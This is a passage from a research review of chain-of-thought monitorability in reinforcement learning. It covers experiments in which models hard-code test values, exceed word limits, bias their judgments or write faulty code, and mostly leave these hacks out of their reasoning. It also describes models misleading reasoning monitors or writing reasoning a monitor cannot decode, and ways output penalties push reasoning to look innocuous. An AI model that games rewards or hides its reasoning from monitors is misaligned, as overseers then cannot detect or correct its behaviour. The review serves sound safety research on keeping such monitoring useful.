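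where π is the probability that the model gives to that output after a particular CoT. If the output is four times as likely after its own CoT as it is on average across the group, the estimate is ln 4, or about 1.39. Now take a CoT that describes a general method and is followed by code that just returns the expected values. That code is roughly as likely after any of the other CoTs, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate is close to 0. The researchers divide the result by the length of the output, scale it, and cap the bonus at 0.5 for MBPP.

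With this bonus added to the same monitor pressure, hacking ended at 11.9%, true solutions at 71.2% and monitor accuracy at 88.9%. A rough calculation shows why a bonus of 0.5 could be enough. Without it, an unflagged hack gets a reward of about 2. An unflagged honest attempt gets 1 plus its chance of passing, or about 1.7 for a model that solves 69% of problems. The difference is about 0.3, which the bonus can make up if it goes mostly to honest attempts.

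In another experiment, the rewards were in direct conflict. Models solved equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 and earned extra reward if a monitor that read only their reasoning predicted that the answer would be wrong. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to leave out steps. The monitor then predicted a wrong answer for nearly all of its CoTs, but the model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60% because it often got the omitted steps wrong. This fits the argument that hiding reasoning lowers performance when a task depends on that reasoning. However, a version with 7 billion parameters could mislead the monitor and still solve the equations.

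The researchers then added the mutual-information bonus to five runs of the smaller model. In one run, the model stopped misleading the monitor and solved nearly every equation. In another, it wrote reasoning that the monitor could not decode, and its accuracy collapsed. The other three runs ended between these two outcomes. The bonus can't rule out reasoning that the monitor can't decode, because it uses the model's own probabilities and so rewards a private code as readily as plain English.

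A monitor can instead read the model's internal activations. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems with a penalty for shortcuts, such as tampering with the tests. Small classifiers scored the model's activations for signs of a shortcut as it wrote code, and these scores determined the penalty. Strong penalties cut the share of cheating among passing solutions from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model kept producing honest, correct solutions, and the classifiers stayed accurate as training changed it.

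Jiang and colleagues attribute part of this to the labels used to train the classifiers. An agent may delete a failing test and still fail another one, and a classifier trained only on successful exploits learns to treat that attempt as innocent. On problems with editable tests, such classifiers ranked shortcut attempts above honest work with an AUC of only 0.13–0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training them on all attempts, successful or not, raised the AUC to 0.96–0.998. They also argue that text gives a monitor limited access to the computation behind it. But they cite earlier work in which models evaded monitors of internal activations too, so such monitors may only be harder to evade. Since the classifiers used the activations behind the code, their success doesn't show that the written reasoning stayed informative.

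Models may also be bad at controlling what they write in their CoT. OpenAI measures this control by instructing models to shape their reasoning in particular ways. It finds that larger models have more control, and that control declines with longer reasoning and further post-training. It also finds that such control is unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at present. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a test of this kind in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, followed the instructions only 3.2% of the time.

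This is somewhat reassuring about a model that decides, or is told, to hide its reasoning. It is weaker evidence about training against a monitor, because reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to follow an instruction. If some rollouts happen to avoid the flag, training makes rollouts like them more common.

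## Pressure on the answer that changes the reasoning

Drori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that a model's reasoning can become less revealing even when developers try to avoid monitor pressure by hiding the CoT from every grader and scoring only the output. They propose two mechanisms. First, the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns for the answer can carry over to the reasoning. Second, innocuous reasoning tends to come before innocuous answers, so rewarding those answers also reinforces the reasoning.

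### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

The shared-reward effect arises because an outcome-only reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use an update of this kind. With the tokens split into two groups, the contribution of one rollout is

A × [ Σ ∇ log π(reasoning tokens) + Σ ∇ log π(answer tokens) ]

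where A is the rollout's advantage and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make a token more likely.

Suppose a model attempts the prime-number task 16 times, and all 16 programs hard-code the values for the three visible tests. Each program earns 1 for passing. A separate grader, which sees the finished program but not the CoT, subtracts 1 if a comment discloses the hard-coding. In half of the rollouts, the model states its plan to hard-code in the CoT, and those programs are more likely to contain such a comment.

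| What the CoT does | Rollouts | Programs with the comment | Average reward | Average reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the plan | 8 | 6 | 0.25 | −0.31 |
| Leaves the plan out | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | +0.31 |

The update makes the CoT less likely to state the plan to hard-code. It doesn't reduce hard-coding itself, because every rollout contains it. After enough steps, neither the comments nor the CoT reveals the hard-coding, but the model still does it.

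The gap between the two rows arises entirely because the grader penalises 6/8 of the answers in one and 1/8 in the other. If the comments were equally common after both kinds of reasoning, the average advantage of each kind would be zero. The effect therefore occurs only when answers depend on the reasoning before them.

Changes to a model's reasoning often change its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by injecting hints into the reasoning of three models. More than 99% of responses contained a certain expected element without the hints, but the share fell below 15% for the Qwen models when hints were added. The hints had less effect on DeepSeek-R1, which still included the element in about 26% of responses after an extreme hint and 44% after a plausible one. This shows that changing the reasoning can change the answer, although injected text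 may have more influence than a model's own passing remarks.

A reward based on answers can even act entirely on the reasoning. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts, but blocks the update to the answer tokens to keep the model from collapsing onto one popular answer. The paper proves that the whole reward signal then passes through the reasoning tokens, so the model can only become more consistent by reasoning differently. In ordinary training, the answer tokens are updated too, but a large part of the change can still occur in the reasoning.

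The shared-weights effect needs no such link between a particular CoT and its answer. If the grader penalises the comment "return the expected values", the update lowers the probability of that phrase at that point in the program. To do so, it changes weights that the model also uses when it reasons. For a small step of size η, the change in the log-probability of a reasoning token is approximately

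η × A × (g_answer · g_reasoning)

where each g is the gradient of one token's log-probability, and the dot product measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If they overlap, penalising the phrase in the answer also makes it less likely in the reasoning. If they are unrelated, the reasoning stays as it was. A model can in principle learn that comments and reasoning call for different styles, since a marker separates them, but the reward gives it little reason to keep them different.

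*Chain of Thought Monitorability* anticipated this effect in July 2025. Its example is a model trained to produce final outputs that look good to a preference model, a program that predicts human ratings. Because transformers usually use the same weights for reasoning and output, this training may also push the CoT to look good to some extent.

That paper also lists two less direct routes. Human raters who can see the CoT may let it affect their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings can pass on the raters' preferences without reading any reasoning. Developers may also use a CoT monitor to find loopholes in their training environments. If they fix only the loopholes that models exploit openly, the next run will still contain those that models exploit without comment. In both cases, the pressure would remain even if no grader in the final run could see the reasoning.

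Not every penalty on outputs is harmful. A penalty on the hard-coding itself would also make CoTs that state a plan to hack rarer, but only because the model would hack less often. A penalty becomes harmful when the grader penalises a sign of the misbehaviour, or mainly catches hacks that are obvious from the model's code. Graders that judge whether an answer looks honest, safe or well written are probably more prone to this problem than programs that check whether the answer works.

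### Uninformative reasoning under the task reward alone

In two experiments by Anwar and colleagues, models hacked the reward without revealing it in their reasoning, even though the reward included no monitor. The first experiment used difficult mathematics questions from the Big-Math collection. The checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and hints in the prompt encouraged the model to explore negative answers. The second asked models to translate mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward required only that the translation compile, so a trivial theorem unrelated to the original statement received the full reward.

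The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on these flawed rewards. They also trained some models on the true reward, which required a correct answer or a faithful translation, and others on the flawed reward plus a bonus for reasoning that a monitor did not flag.

| Task | What earned reward | Hacking | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | True reward | 2.6% | 90.2% |
| Big-Math | Flawed reward | 99.1% | 31.9% |
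| Big-Math | Flawed reward and the monitor's verdict | 96.9% | 6.4% |
| Lean 4 | True reward | 7.2% | 78.7% |
| Lean 4 | Flawed reward | 85.1% | 16.0% |
| Lean 4 | Flawed reward and the monitor's verdict | 98.4% | 0.8% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that obfuscation can arise without any optimisation pressure on the CoT. They found CoTs that looked like genuine attempts, with correct intermediate steps, followed by outputs that exploited the loophole. Under the flawed reward, the Lean reasoning scored 4 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.98 for how completely it covered the steps leading to the output.

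The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hacking rate changed at the same time. On Big-Math, nearly every attempt under the flawed reward was a hack, so the monitor's recall must have been about 32%. Under the true reward, only 2.6% of attempts were hacks, so the 90.2% accuracy mostly reflects how well the monitor cleared attempts that weren't hacks, and gives almost no information about how many hacks it would have caught.

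In a repetition of the Lean experiment with Gemma-4-12B-IT, a Google model, hacking under the flawed reward rose from 5.6% at the start of training to 83.2% at the end, while monitor accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1%. A monitor that caught 5% of hacks and cleared 78% of other attempts throughout training would produce nearly the same accuracy figures, so the monitor's recall may not have fallen at all. These figures don't show whether the reasoning became less revealing during training or revealed equally little about this kind of hack from the start.

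The researchers' estimate of the mutual information between CoT and output gives mixed support. On Big-Math, it ended lower under the flawed reward (−0.116) than under the true reward (−0.011). On Lean, it ended at 0.019 under both rewards.

The experiments also don't isolate either of Drori and colleagues' mechanisms, since no grader penalised outputs for looking suspicious. A simpler explanation is that the hacks required no reasoning. A model can write a sensible derivation and then give a negative number. Once nearly every attempt does this and earns full reward, the update doesn't favour a CoT that mentions the loophole. Yan and Hewitt likewise trained models on rewards that contradicted the task and found that the models' reasoning rarely revealed the hack.

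An outcome-only reward does not always lead to uninformative reasoning either. The models that learned to hack the visible tests on MBPP still usually revealed their hacks in the CoT. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on automatically checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable, but that the gains depend heavily on the training data. The paper links those gains to a narrower range of outputs and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the reasoning. So a monitor's performance may improve during training without the CoT having more influence on the answer.

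### Spread to tasks without the penalty

Hadida and colleagues (2026) report that penalising a model's outputs on some tasks may also make its reasoning less informative on others. In Anwar and colleagues' summary of the finding, models learn to obfuscate from output supervision, without feedback from a CoT monitor, and the obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks. This matters because a developer might accept less informative reasoning on the penalised tasks if the reasoning elsewhere stayed informative.

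Shared weights are the likely reason. The shared-reward effect acts directly only on rollouts that receive the penalty, so a coding penalty cannot directly reinforce or suppress a CoT about booking flights. But if the model learns a general habit of leaving certain things unsaid, it also uses the weights that carry that habit when it books flights.

A penalty applied to one kind of task can also change the model's reasoning on others, so those other tasks may not be a reliable baseline. Suppose a developer penalises suspicious comments in coding tasks and uses the same model's browsing tasks as an untreated comparison. If the penalty raised the monitor's miss rate from 30% to 50% on both, the developer would see no difference between them and might conclude that the penalty did nothing. Only a comparison with an earlier checkpoint, or with a separate run without the penalty, would show the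 increase.

### Separating the two updates

Drori and colleagues' remedies separate the update to the reasoning from the update to the answer. The separation can happen in two places, and each addresses a different mechanism.

The easier change is to add a mask, which controls which tokens each reward affects. In the example with 16 rollouts, the reward for passing the tests would still apply to every token, but the penalty for the comment would apply only to the program. All 16 rollouts passed, so the reasoning tokens would have an advantage of zero. The program tokens would have an advantage of −0.56 if the program included the comment and +0.44 if it didn't. The model would learn to drop the comment, but it would have no direct incentive to stop stating the plan in its CoT.

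The more resource-intensive change is to use two sets of weights, with one model writing the reasoning and another reading it and writing the answer. What the second model learns about comments then stays in that model. But if the reasoning model still receives the full reward, including the penalty, it can learn through the shared-reward effect which CoTs lead the second model to write clean answers.

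| Training set-up | Penalty directly changes the reasoning tokens | Habits can carry over through shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | Yes |
| Mask only | No | Yes |
| Separate models, same reward | Yes | No |
| Separate models and a mask | No | No |

*MCPDisCo* (2026), a method for training agents that use external tools, uses two masks. One selects the model's explicit thoughts, and the other selects its tool calls, their arguments and its final answers. Each group of tokens gets its own advantage, so a reward for tool use no longer directly changes the probability of the reasoning tokens. The paper says the two groups are still not independent, because actions depend on the reasoning before them and both come from the same parameters. The method also gives the reasoning its own reward, so someone who copied it unchanged would be grading the CoT again. Developers who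 want to protect monitorability should give the reasoning only the task reward.

Masking has a drawback when the penalty targets real misbehaviour. If a model plans its hacks in the CoT, the most direct way to stop them is to change its reasoning, which the mask rules out. Training has to teach the model to depart from its plan in the answer instead. A model might then write "just return the right values" and follow it with an honest program, which a monitor would wrongly flag as a hack. Enough rollouts like this would weaken the connection between reasoning and action that makes the CoT useful to a monitor.

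There is some evidence that this drawback could be large. When Anwar and colleagues repaired a model that had learned to hide its hacks on MBPP, they also used masks. The reward for informative reasoning applied only to the reasoning tokens, and a penalty for altering what the model does after a given CoT applied only to the output tokens. They then combined CoTs from one version of the model with the code-writing behaviour of the other. Most of the improvement in the code came from the new CoTs, while changes to how the model wrote code after a given CoT made little difference. In that experiment at least, behaviour improved mainly through changes to the reasoning, which a masked penalty could not have relied on.

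A developer could therefore use different updates for different penalties. Penalties from a reliable test for hacks can apply to the whole rollout, while the mask is better suited to penalties from a grader that judges the answer's tone or appearance. The choice is harder when a grader detects some of the real misbehaviour and some of its surface signs, as most language models that judge outputs probably do.

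### Whether it is enough not to grade the reasoning

The experiments on Big-Math and Lean support the rule against grading the CoT. On Big-Math, the hacking rate was almost the same with and without the monitor's verdict in the reward, so the two runs are easy to compare. Recall was about 32% without the verdict and at most 7% with it. On Lean, recall was at most 19% without the verdict and below 1% with it. Direct pressure made already uninformative reasoning much less informative. A developer who drops the rule because reasoning can deteriorate anyway would lose whatever evidence is left.

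But following the rule doesn't show that the reasoning is still informative. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research makes this point about OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning. Redwood notes that reinforcement learning on outputs has been observed to affect the CoT, and that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on unmonitorable reasoning if an earlier model's training had a problem. It considers it very plausible that these two factors matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns outside campaigners and company staff against focusing too heavily on that one mistake.

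Developers cannot stop grading outputs, because reinforcement learning needs something to score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* left open what kinds and amounts of direct and indirect pressure are safe, and the later experiments have not established a threshold. A developer can check whether a grader had access to the CoT by inspecting the training code. To find out whether an output penalty changed the reasoning, someone has to compare the monitor's recall on known misbehaviour with and without the penalty. The first check is much easier to automate, and companies may treat it as a substitute for the second.

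### From small experiments to large training runs

Anwar and colleagues used Qwen and Gemma models with 7 and 12 billion parameters and chose tasks with obvious loopholes, so the exact rates are unlikely to carry over to frontier models. The mechanisms might carry over, because they depend on one set of weights and one advantage for the whole rollout, which large models usually have too.

The difference in training length is probably more worrying. Yan and Hewitt's longest runs had 800 steps, with at most 128 rollouts per step and 8,192 tokens per rollout, so each run used at most about 840 million tokens. Redwood Research guesses that the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion. If so, just 0.015% of that training would be 1.5 billion tokens, more than any one of Yan and Hewitt's runs.

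A weak pressure with no visible effect in a small study could therefore matter in production. Redwood Research assumes, as a rough approximation, that the number of rollouts needed to change the CoT by a given amount is inversely proportional to the strength of the pressure. An influence on the reward that is 10,000 times weaker would then need 10,000 times as many rollouts. The simplest form of policy-gradient training with small steps should behave this way. The review reports no strong evidence against the assumption, but frontier training uses more complicated methods, and the companies that run it probably know much more about how such effects scale.

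Other differences may have the opposite effect. Frontier models train on harder tasks, where leaving out part of the reasoning is more likely to cause errors, as it did for the smaller Qwen model on the equations. The task reward would then counteract the penalty.

Redwood Research adds that different properties of the CoT may change at different speeds. OpenAI's experiments with various amounts of CoT grading looked at properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. A rare admission of a misaligned goal could be more or less sensitive to training than those properties. Under output penalties, the average monitorability score could likewise stay stable while a few rare sentences disappear, and those may be the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

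## Wrong rewards with no monitor in the training

A reward can be misspecified, meaning that it favours something other than what the task asks for, even if it includes no monitor and no judgment of how an answer looks. Models trained on such rewards in the Big-Math and Lean experiments hacked without saying so, but their changing hack rates made it hard to tell how the reward had affected their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt, at Columbia University, therefore compared each model trained on a wrong reward with a counterpart trained on the right one.

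### One base model, two rewards

The twin models start from the same base model and train on the same prompts. The control is trained with the true reward, which matches the instruction in the prompt, and the misaligned model is trained with the misspecified reward, so any consistent difference between them comes from the reward. Yan and Hewitt ran everything three times with different random seeds, which gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

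Identical prompts also make monitoring harder. In the hint experiments, a monitor could check whether the CoT mentioned the cue in the prompt, but here the prompt contains no such cue.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* had already compared hacking and non-hacking models trained on the same task. In half of its settings, only the reward was flawed. The mathematics checker had the same negative-number loophole as in the Big-Math experiment, and the coding checker accepted any program containing the word "else". The mathematics models wrote an ordinary derivation and put a minus sign in front of the result. One small coding model stopped writing a CoT.

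Yan and Hewitt used three tasks:

| Task | Instruction | True reward | Misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most N words | 1 for staying within the limit | 1 for exceeding it |
| Judging | Score two responses fairly | Highest for an even split | Highest for 0.9 to Gemini's response and 0.1 to Claude's |
| Coding | Write a program that passes all tests | 1 for passing all ten tests | 1 for passing at least one test and failing at least one |

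Yan and Hewitt set the word limit separately for each base model, between 909 and 1,472 words, so that about 10% of the model's ordinary responses would exceed it. For the judging task, they chose pairs of responses that human raters had liked equally. A verdict counts as a hack if it gives Gemini's response more than 0.7, which is halfway between an even split and a 0.9–0.1 split. None of the base models leaned strongly towards Gemini before training, so the models had to learn the bias. For the coding task, Yan and Hewitt removed the sample inputs and outputs from the problems so that the models could not see any of the tests.

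The base models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. The monitors were two other OpenAI models, gpt-5.6-luna and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini. They read the prompt, the stated purpose of the task and the CoT, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing that purpose.

These rewards are more perverse than most real mistakes. An ordinary incomplete test suite gives full reward to correct programs and some faulty ones, but this coding reward gives a correct program nothing. The results therefore come from what is probably the extreme case, in which the reward contradicts the instruction.

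A model can learn these hacks without planning them. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts on the length task, the model plans in every CoT to stay within the limit, but one response exceeds it by accident. That response earns 1, the other seven earn 0, and the group average is 0.125. Yan and Hewitt subtract this average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the long response has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. The update then makes the long response more likely, along with the CoT in which the model planned to stay within the limit.

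### Correcting for hacks the control also commits

On the coding task, the control sometimes passes a few tests and fails others because of an ordinary bug. The misaligned model presumably makes some of the same mistakes, and a monitor should not lose credit for finding no sign of a wrong reward in them. The intervention g-mean², which comes from OpenAI's evaluation suite, allows for this. If p₁ is the misaligned model's hack rate and p₀ is the control's, then

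R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

corrected recall = min(1, recall / R)

intervention g-mean² = corrected recall × √(s₁ × s₀)

where s₁ is the share of the misaligned model's non-hacking rollouts that the monitor leaves unflagged, and s₀ is the share of all the control's rollouts that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose each model produces 100 rollouts. The misaligned model hacks in 60 of them and the control in 15, so R is (60 − 15)/60 = 0.75. If the monitor flags 18 of the 60 hacks, its recall is 0.30 and its corrected recall is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. If it also flags 4 of the misaligned model's other 40 rollouts and 10 of the control's 100, s₁ and s₀ are both 0.90, and the score is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36.

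The correction gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt. It attributes 45 hacks to the reward and assumes that all 18 flags fell on those. If 15 of the flags fell on the other 15 hacks, the monitor caught only 3 of the 45, or about 7%. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the corrected recall is an upper bound on the share of caused outcomes that a monitor detects, and that the matching lower bound is

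max(0, (recall + R − 1) / R)

which gives 0.05/0.75 ≈ 0.07 in this example. Their proof concerns changes to a prompt, but the same counting works for a change of reward. The two bounds coincide when the control never hacks. That was the case in the main experiments on length and judging, so the uncertainty affects only the coding scores.

The correction also raises the score for guessing. A monitor that flips a coin would score 0.33 in this example, compared with 0.25 if the control never hacked.

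### What the monitors missed

The controls hacked at an average rate of 0.05 and the misaligned models at 0.87. Even the stronger monitor flagged only 18% of the misaligned models' hacks. The table gives the range across the three base models at the end of training.

| Task | Control hack rate | Misaligned hack rate | Intervention g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging | 0.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.01–0.04 |
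| Coding | 0.11–0.15 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.00–0.27 |

The average score was 0.13 with the stronger monitor and 0.04 with the weaker one. This small gain came entirely from length and coding. Upgrading the monitor helped when the CoT contained information that a careful reader could use to predict the hack.

The lowest score on the length task, Nemotron's 0.08, is less reliable than the rest because it depends on s₁, which covers only rollouts without a hack, and Nemotron produced almost none. Yan and Hewitt also report a second score, the reward-intent g-mean², which measures whether the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on. It multiplies the share of all the misaligned model's rollouts that the monitor flags by the share of the control's rollouts that it leaves unflagged. Nemotron scored 0.31, about the same as the other two models. That is still poor, since it means the monitor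 missed roughly two-thirds of the hacks.

### Two patterns in the reasoning

On the length task, the CoTs mostly discussed how to stay within the word limit, but the responses ran up to three times over it. The stronger monitor caught some of these responses because their CoTs listed more topics than a short answer could cover.

On the judging task, the CoTs rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. A monitor reading one verdict at a time would have had little evidence of bias anyway, because strongly preferring one response to another is not unusual. The bias becomes obvious only across many verdicts, when Gemini's response gets the higher score every time.

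The second pattern appeared on the coding task. In some runs, the reasoning of the two gpt-oss models shrank to phrases such as "Output code". In others, it stayed long and included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for errors. The scores therefore varied greatly between seeds, and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.27 with a spread of 0.27. Even when the monitor succeeded, it did so by finding a bug in the draft, which it could do without any statement in the CoT that the bug was deliberate.

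This may explain why the results differed on MBPP, where models trained only on the visible tests usually revealed their hacks. Those models could see two of the tests, and a plan to return the expected values for them takes only a sentence of CoT to state. When the tests are hidden and the reward favours faulty code, the hack is an error somewhere in an otherwise normal program.

Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the low coding scores. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to reason in fewer tokens. In one example, the CoT became about 70% shorter and a monitor could still detect what had influenced the answer as well as before. Monitorability fell only under very heavy compression, and how far it fell depended on how much shorter the CoT was than the base model's, not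 on its absolute length. But the influences in those tests were cues such as a colleague's opinion, which a model can acknowledge in one sentence. Showing that a program is faulty takes much more text, none of which appears in a CoT such as "Output code".

Yan and Hewitt did not reward short reasoning. A rollout that used up its token budget earned −1, which may have slightly encouraged shorter reasoning on hard problems. The wrong reward also gave models less need to reason, since a program only had to work in part. Comparing their reasoning with the controls' would help show whether the wrong reward caused the collapse or the training would have shortened the CoTs anyway.

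Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the contradiction between prompt and reward caused the low scores. They repeated the length task without stating the limit in the prompt, while still rewarding responses that exceeded it. The average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, although gpt-oss-20b's score fell from 0.31 to 0.15 and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.23 to 0.37. Both models wrote longer CoTs than before, and gpt-oss-20b's were slightly longer on average (250 words, compared with 236). But gpt-oss-120b's CoTs listed more topics, which signalled that a long answer was coming.

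A monitor can therefore fail even without an explicit contradiction. However, this result is weaker evidence about misbehaviour, because a model that exceeds an unstated limit has not disobeyed the prompt, so there is no violation for its chain of thought to reveal.

### Teaching a model to state its reward

If a CoT mostly discusses what is in the prompt, a developer could describe the real reward there. But a developer who knew the reward was wrong would normally have fixed it. Yan and Hewitt's method, reward description training, uses a first training run to infer what the reward favours and then trains the model again.

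During the first run, the researchers sample responses to 50 held-out prompts every ten steps and store them with their rewards. They pick the five prompts whose rewards varied most and show another model, gpt-5.6-terra, a selection of high- and low-scoring responses to each. They also give it the stated purpose of the task, with a warning that the reward may not match that purpose. The model then writes eight candidate descriptions of what earns a high score. The researchers add each description to the untrained base model's prompts and keep the one that raises the base model's reward the most.

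One description chosen for the length task was "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit." The descriptions for the judging task identified the preference for Gemini, which did not depend on the quality of the response.

The second run starts again from the base model. For each prompt, the model generates half of the rollouts with the description added and half without it, but the update treats them all as responses to the ordinary prompt. Suppose four of eight rollouts are generated with the description, and their CoTs say that the answer should exceed the limit. If those four answers exceed it and the other four don't, the model becomes more likely to write such CoTs and answers even without the description.

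Leaving the description out of half of the rollouts is important because, in early experiments, adding it to all of them made nearly every CoT mention the reward. High- and low-scoring rollouts then both mentioned the reward, so the update did little to reinforce mentioning it.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had earlier trained models to acknowledge cues in the prompt that influenced their answers, using CoTs rewritten to mention those cues. This remedy needs more advance knowledge because the developer has to know which cues to look for, and a word count or a hidden test never appears in the prompt as a cue.

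With description training, the monitor's average recall rose from 0.18 to 0.85. Some CoTs now stated the hack outright, for instance "We need to produce buggy solution". The table compares ordinary training on the wrong reward with description training.

| Task and model | Intervention g-mean² | Hack rate | Reward-intent g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.85 |
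| Length, gpt-oss-120b | 0.23 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| Length, Nemotron | 0.08 → 0.32 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.31 → 0.84 |
| Judging, gpt-oss-20b | 0.01 → 0.36 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Judging, gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 → 0.52 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 0.44 |
| Judging, Nemotron | 0.02 → 0.25 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.15 |
| Coding, gpt-oss-20b | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.67 → 0.55 | 0.26 → 0.85 |
| Coding, gpt-oss-120b | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.24 → 0.63 |
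| Coding, Nemotron | 0.00 → 0.15 | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.97 |

The models still hacked at an average rate of 0.79, so the method mainly makes hacking visible and does little to stop it. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on the length task. Its hack rate fell to 0.45, and its monitorability did not improve on either measure. Yan and Hewitt attribute the lack of improvement to the smaller number of hacks but don't explain why this model hacked less. It may have tended to obey the word limit once it stated the conflict openly in its reasoning.

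### False positives and wrong descriptions

Description training also made the monitor flag more rollouts that were not hacks. On the coding task, much of the increase comes from how rollouts are labeled. A program that fails all ten tests earns nothing even under the wrong reward, so it is labeled as not a hack, even if the CoT contains a plan to write faulty code. Flagging such a rollout is reasonable but counts as a false positive. That explains why Nemotron's intervention score on coding reached only 0.15 while its reward-intent score reached 0.97.

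The false positives on the controls are more serious, because Yan and Hewitt gave the controls the same treatment. On the judging task, the control was given a description of the true reward, which instructed it to give scores close to a tie regardless of the responses' quality. The control repeated this in its CoTs, and the monitor often flagged them. The low reward-intent scores for gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron suggest that the monitor flagged more than half of those two models' control rollouts.

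The monitor was partly right, though. The prompt asked for a fair judgment, and a model that declares a tie without considering the responses isn't judging them. The model earned full reward only because people had liked both responses equally in every pair in the dataset. So the "true" reward was slightly misspecified too, as the description showed.

Other descriptions were wrong. For two of the coding controls, gpt-5.6-terra suggested that the grader favored familiar-looking code and might reject valid but unusual solutions. The grader ran ten tests, and style did not affect the score. A developer who trusted those descriptions would have looked for a flaw that didn't exist.

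A correct description may be more useful than the training that follows. One coding description called the reward "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent". A developer who read this could fix the reward and would not need a model that hacks openly. The second run makes more sense when a developer has too many training environments to check every description by hand, or wants a monitor to catch individual hacks from a model that has already learned them.

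### Whether this is concealment

Yan and Hewitt's training did not reward models for leaving the hack out of their CoT. Unlike the output penalties in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, the rewards depended only on word counts, scores and test results, so two rollouts with the same output earned the same reward whether or not the CoT mentioned the hack. The models also began to mention the hack once training favoured CoTs that did, which is hard to explain if they had a settled tendency to hide it.

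The length and judging results show little sign of obfuscation, because the monitorability scores stayed low throughout training while the hack rate rose. Hacks were rare at the start, so there was hardly any informative reasoning about them to lose. "Degrades" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for these results. It seems more accurate to say that training made the model hack more often without making it explain the hacks in its CoT. The collapsed CoTs on the coding task are closer to obfuscation, since those runs did lose text that a monitor could have used.

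If monitor pressure has damaged a model's reasoning, the developer can take the monitor out of the reward. Here the reward included no monitor, so the developer has to correct the reward or give the model some reason to mention it.

Another test by Yan and Hewitt helps locate the missing information. They gave the untrained base model a CoT from a misaligned model, as if it were the base model's own reasoning, and had the base model write the output. If the base model then hacks, the CoT must contain whatever leads to the hack, because the base model never trained on the wrong reward.

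On the length task, base models given CoTs from ordinary training exceeded the limit 85–93% of the time, compared with about 10% for their own responses, although those CoTs mostly stated an intention to stay within it. The long lists of topics in the CoTs seem to have had more effect than the stated intention. The CoTs therefore contained evidence of the hack, but the monitor usually missed it. A monitor asked to estimate the length of the coming answer might have done better.

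On the judging task, the base models hacked 75–93% of the time, mostly because the CoT often ended with the biased score and the models copied it. The rate is therefore weak evidence about whether the reasoning led to the score.

In coding, by contrast, the base models produced hacks only 26–36% of the time when given CoTs from ordinary training, compared with 59–67% for the misaligned models themselves. With CoTs from description training, the rate was 49–67%. Under ordinary training, much of the hack therefore seems to have come from how the model wrote code after its reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* found something similar in mathematics. When the researchers cut a hacking model's derivation short and forced an answer, it consistently gave negative numbers early on, so the rest of the derivation had little effect on the sign. Where the CoT is just "Output code", even a much better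 monitor would find nothing in it to flag, and a developer would have to run the program against a full set of tests.

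## Reasoning graded by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided whether a grader could read the CoT. Developers of frontier models make the same decision across many training tasks, and they can get it wrong without noticing. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders had been able to read the reasoning of released models during reinforcement learning, which both companies had meant to prevent.

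This pressure is less specific than training against a monitor because, as far as anyone has reported, nobody asked these graders to look for misbehaviour in the reasoning. A grader that receives the CoT may ignore it or may lower the score because of a sentence in it. The damage therefore depends on how often graders had access to the CoT and how much it changed their scores.

### The rule against grading reasoning

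Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of the model Claude Mythos Preview, that it does not train against any monitoring that reads CoTs or internal activations. In December 2025, it made a similar statement when it amended the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing that model's tests, to clarify that it was still not training on the CoT (Anthropic, 2025).

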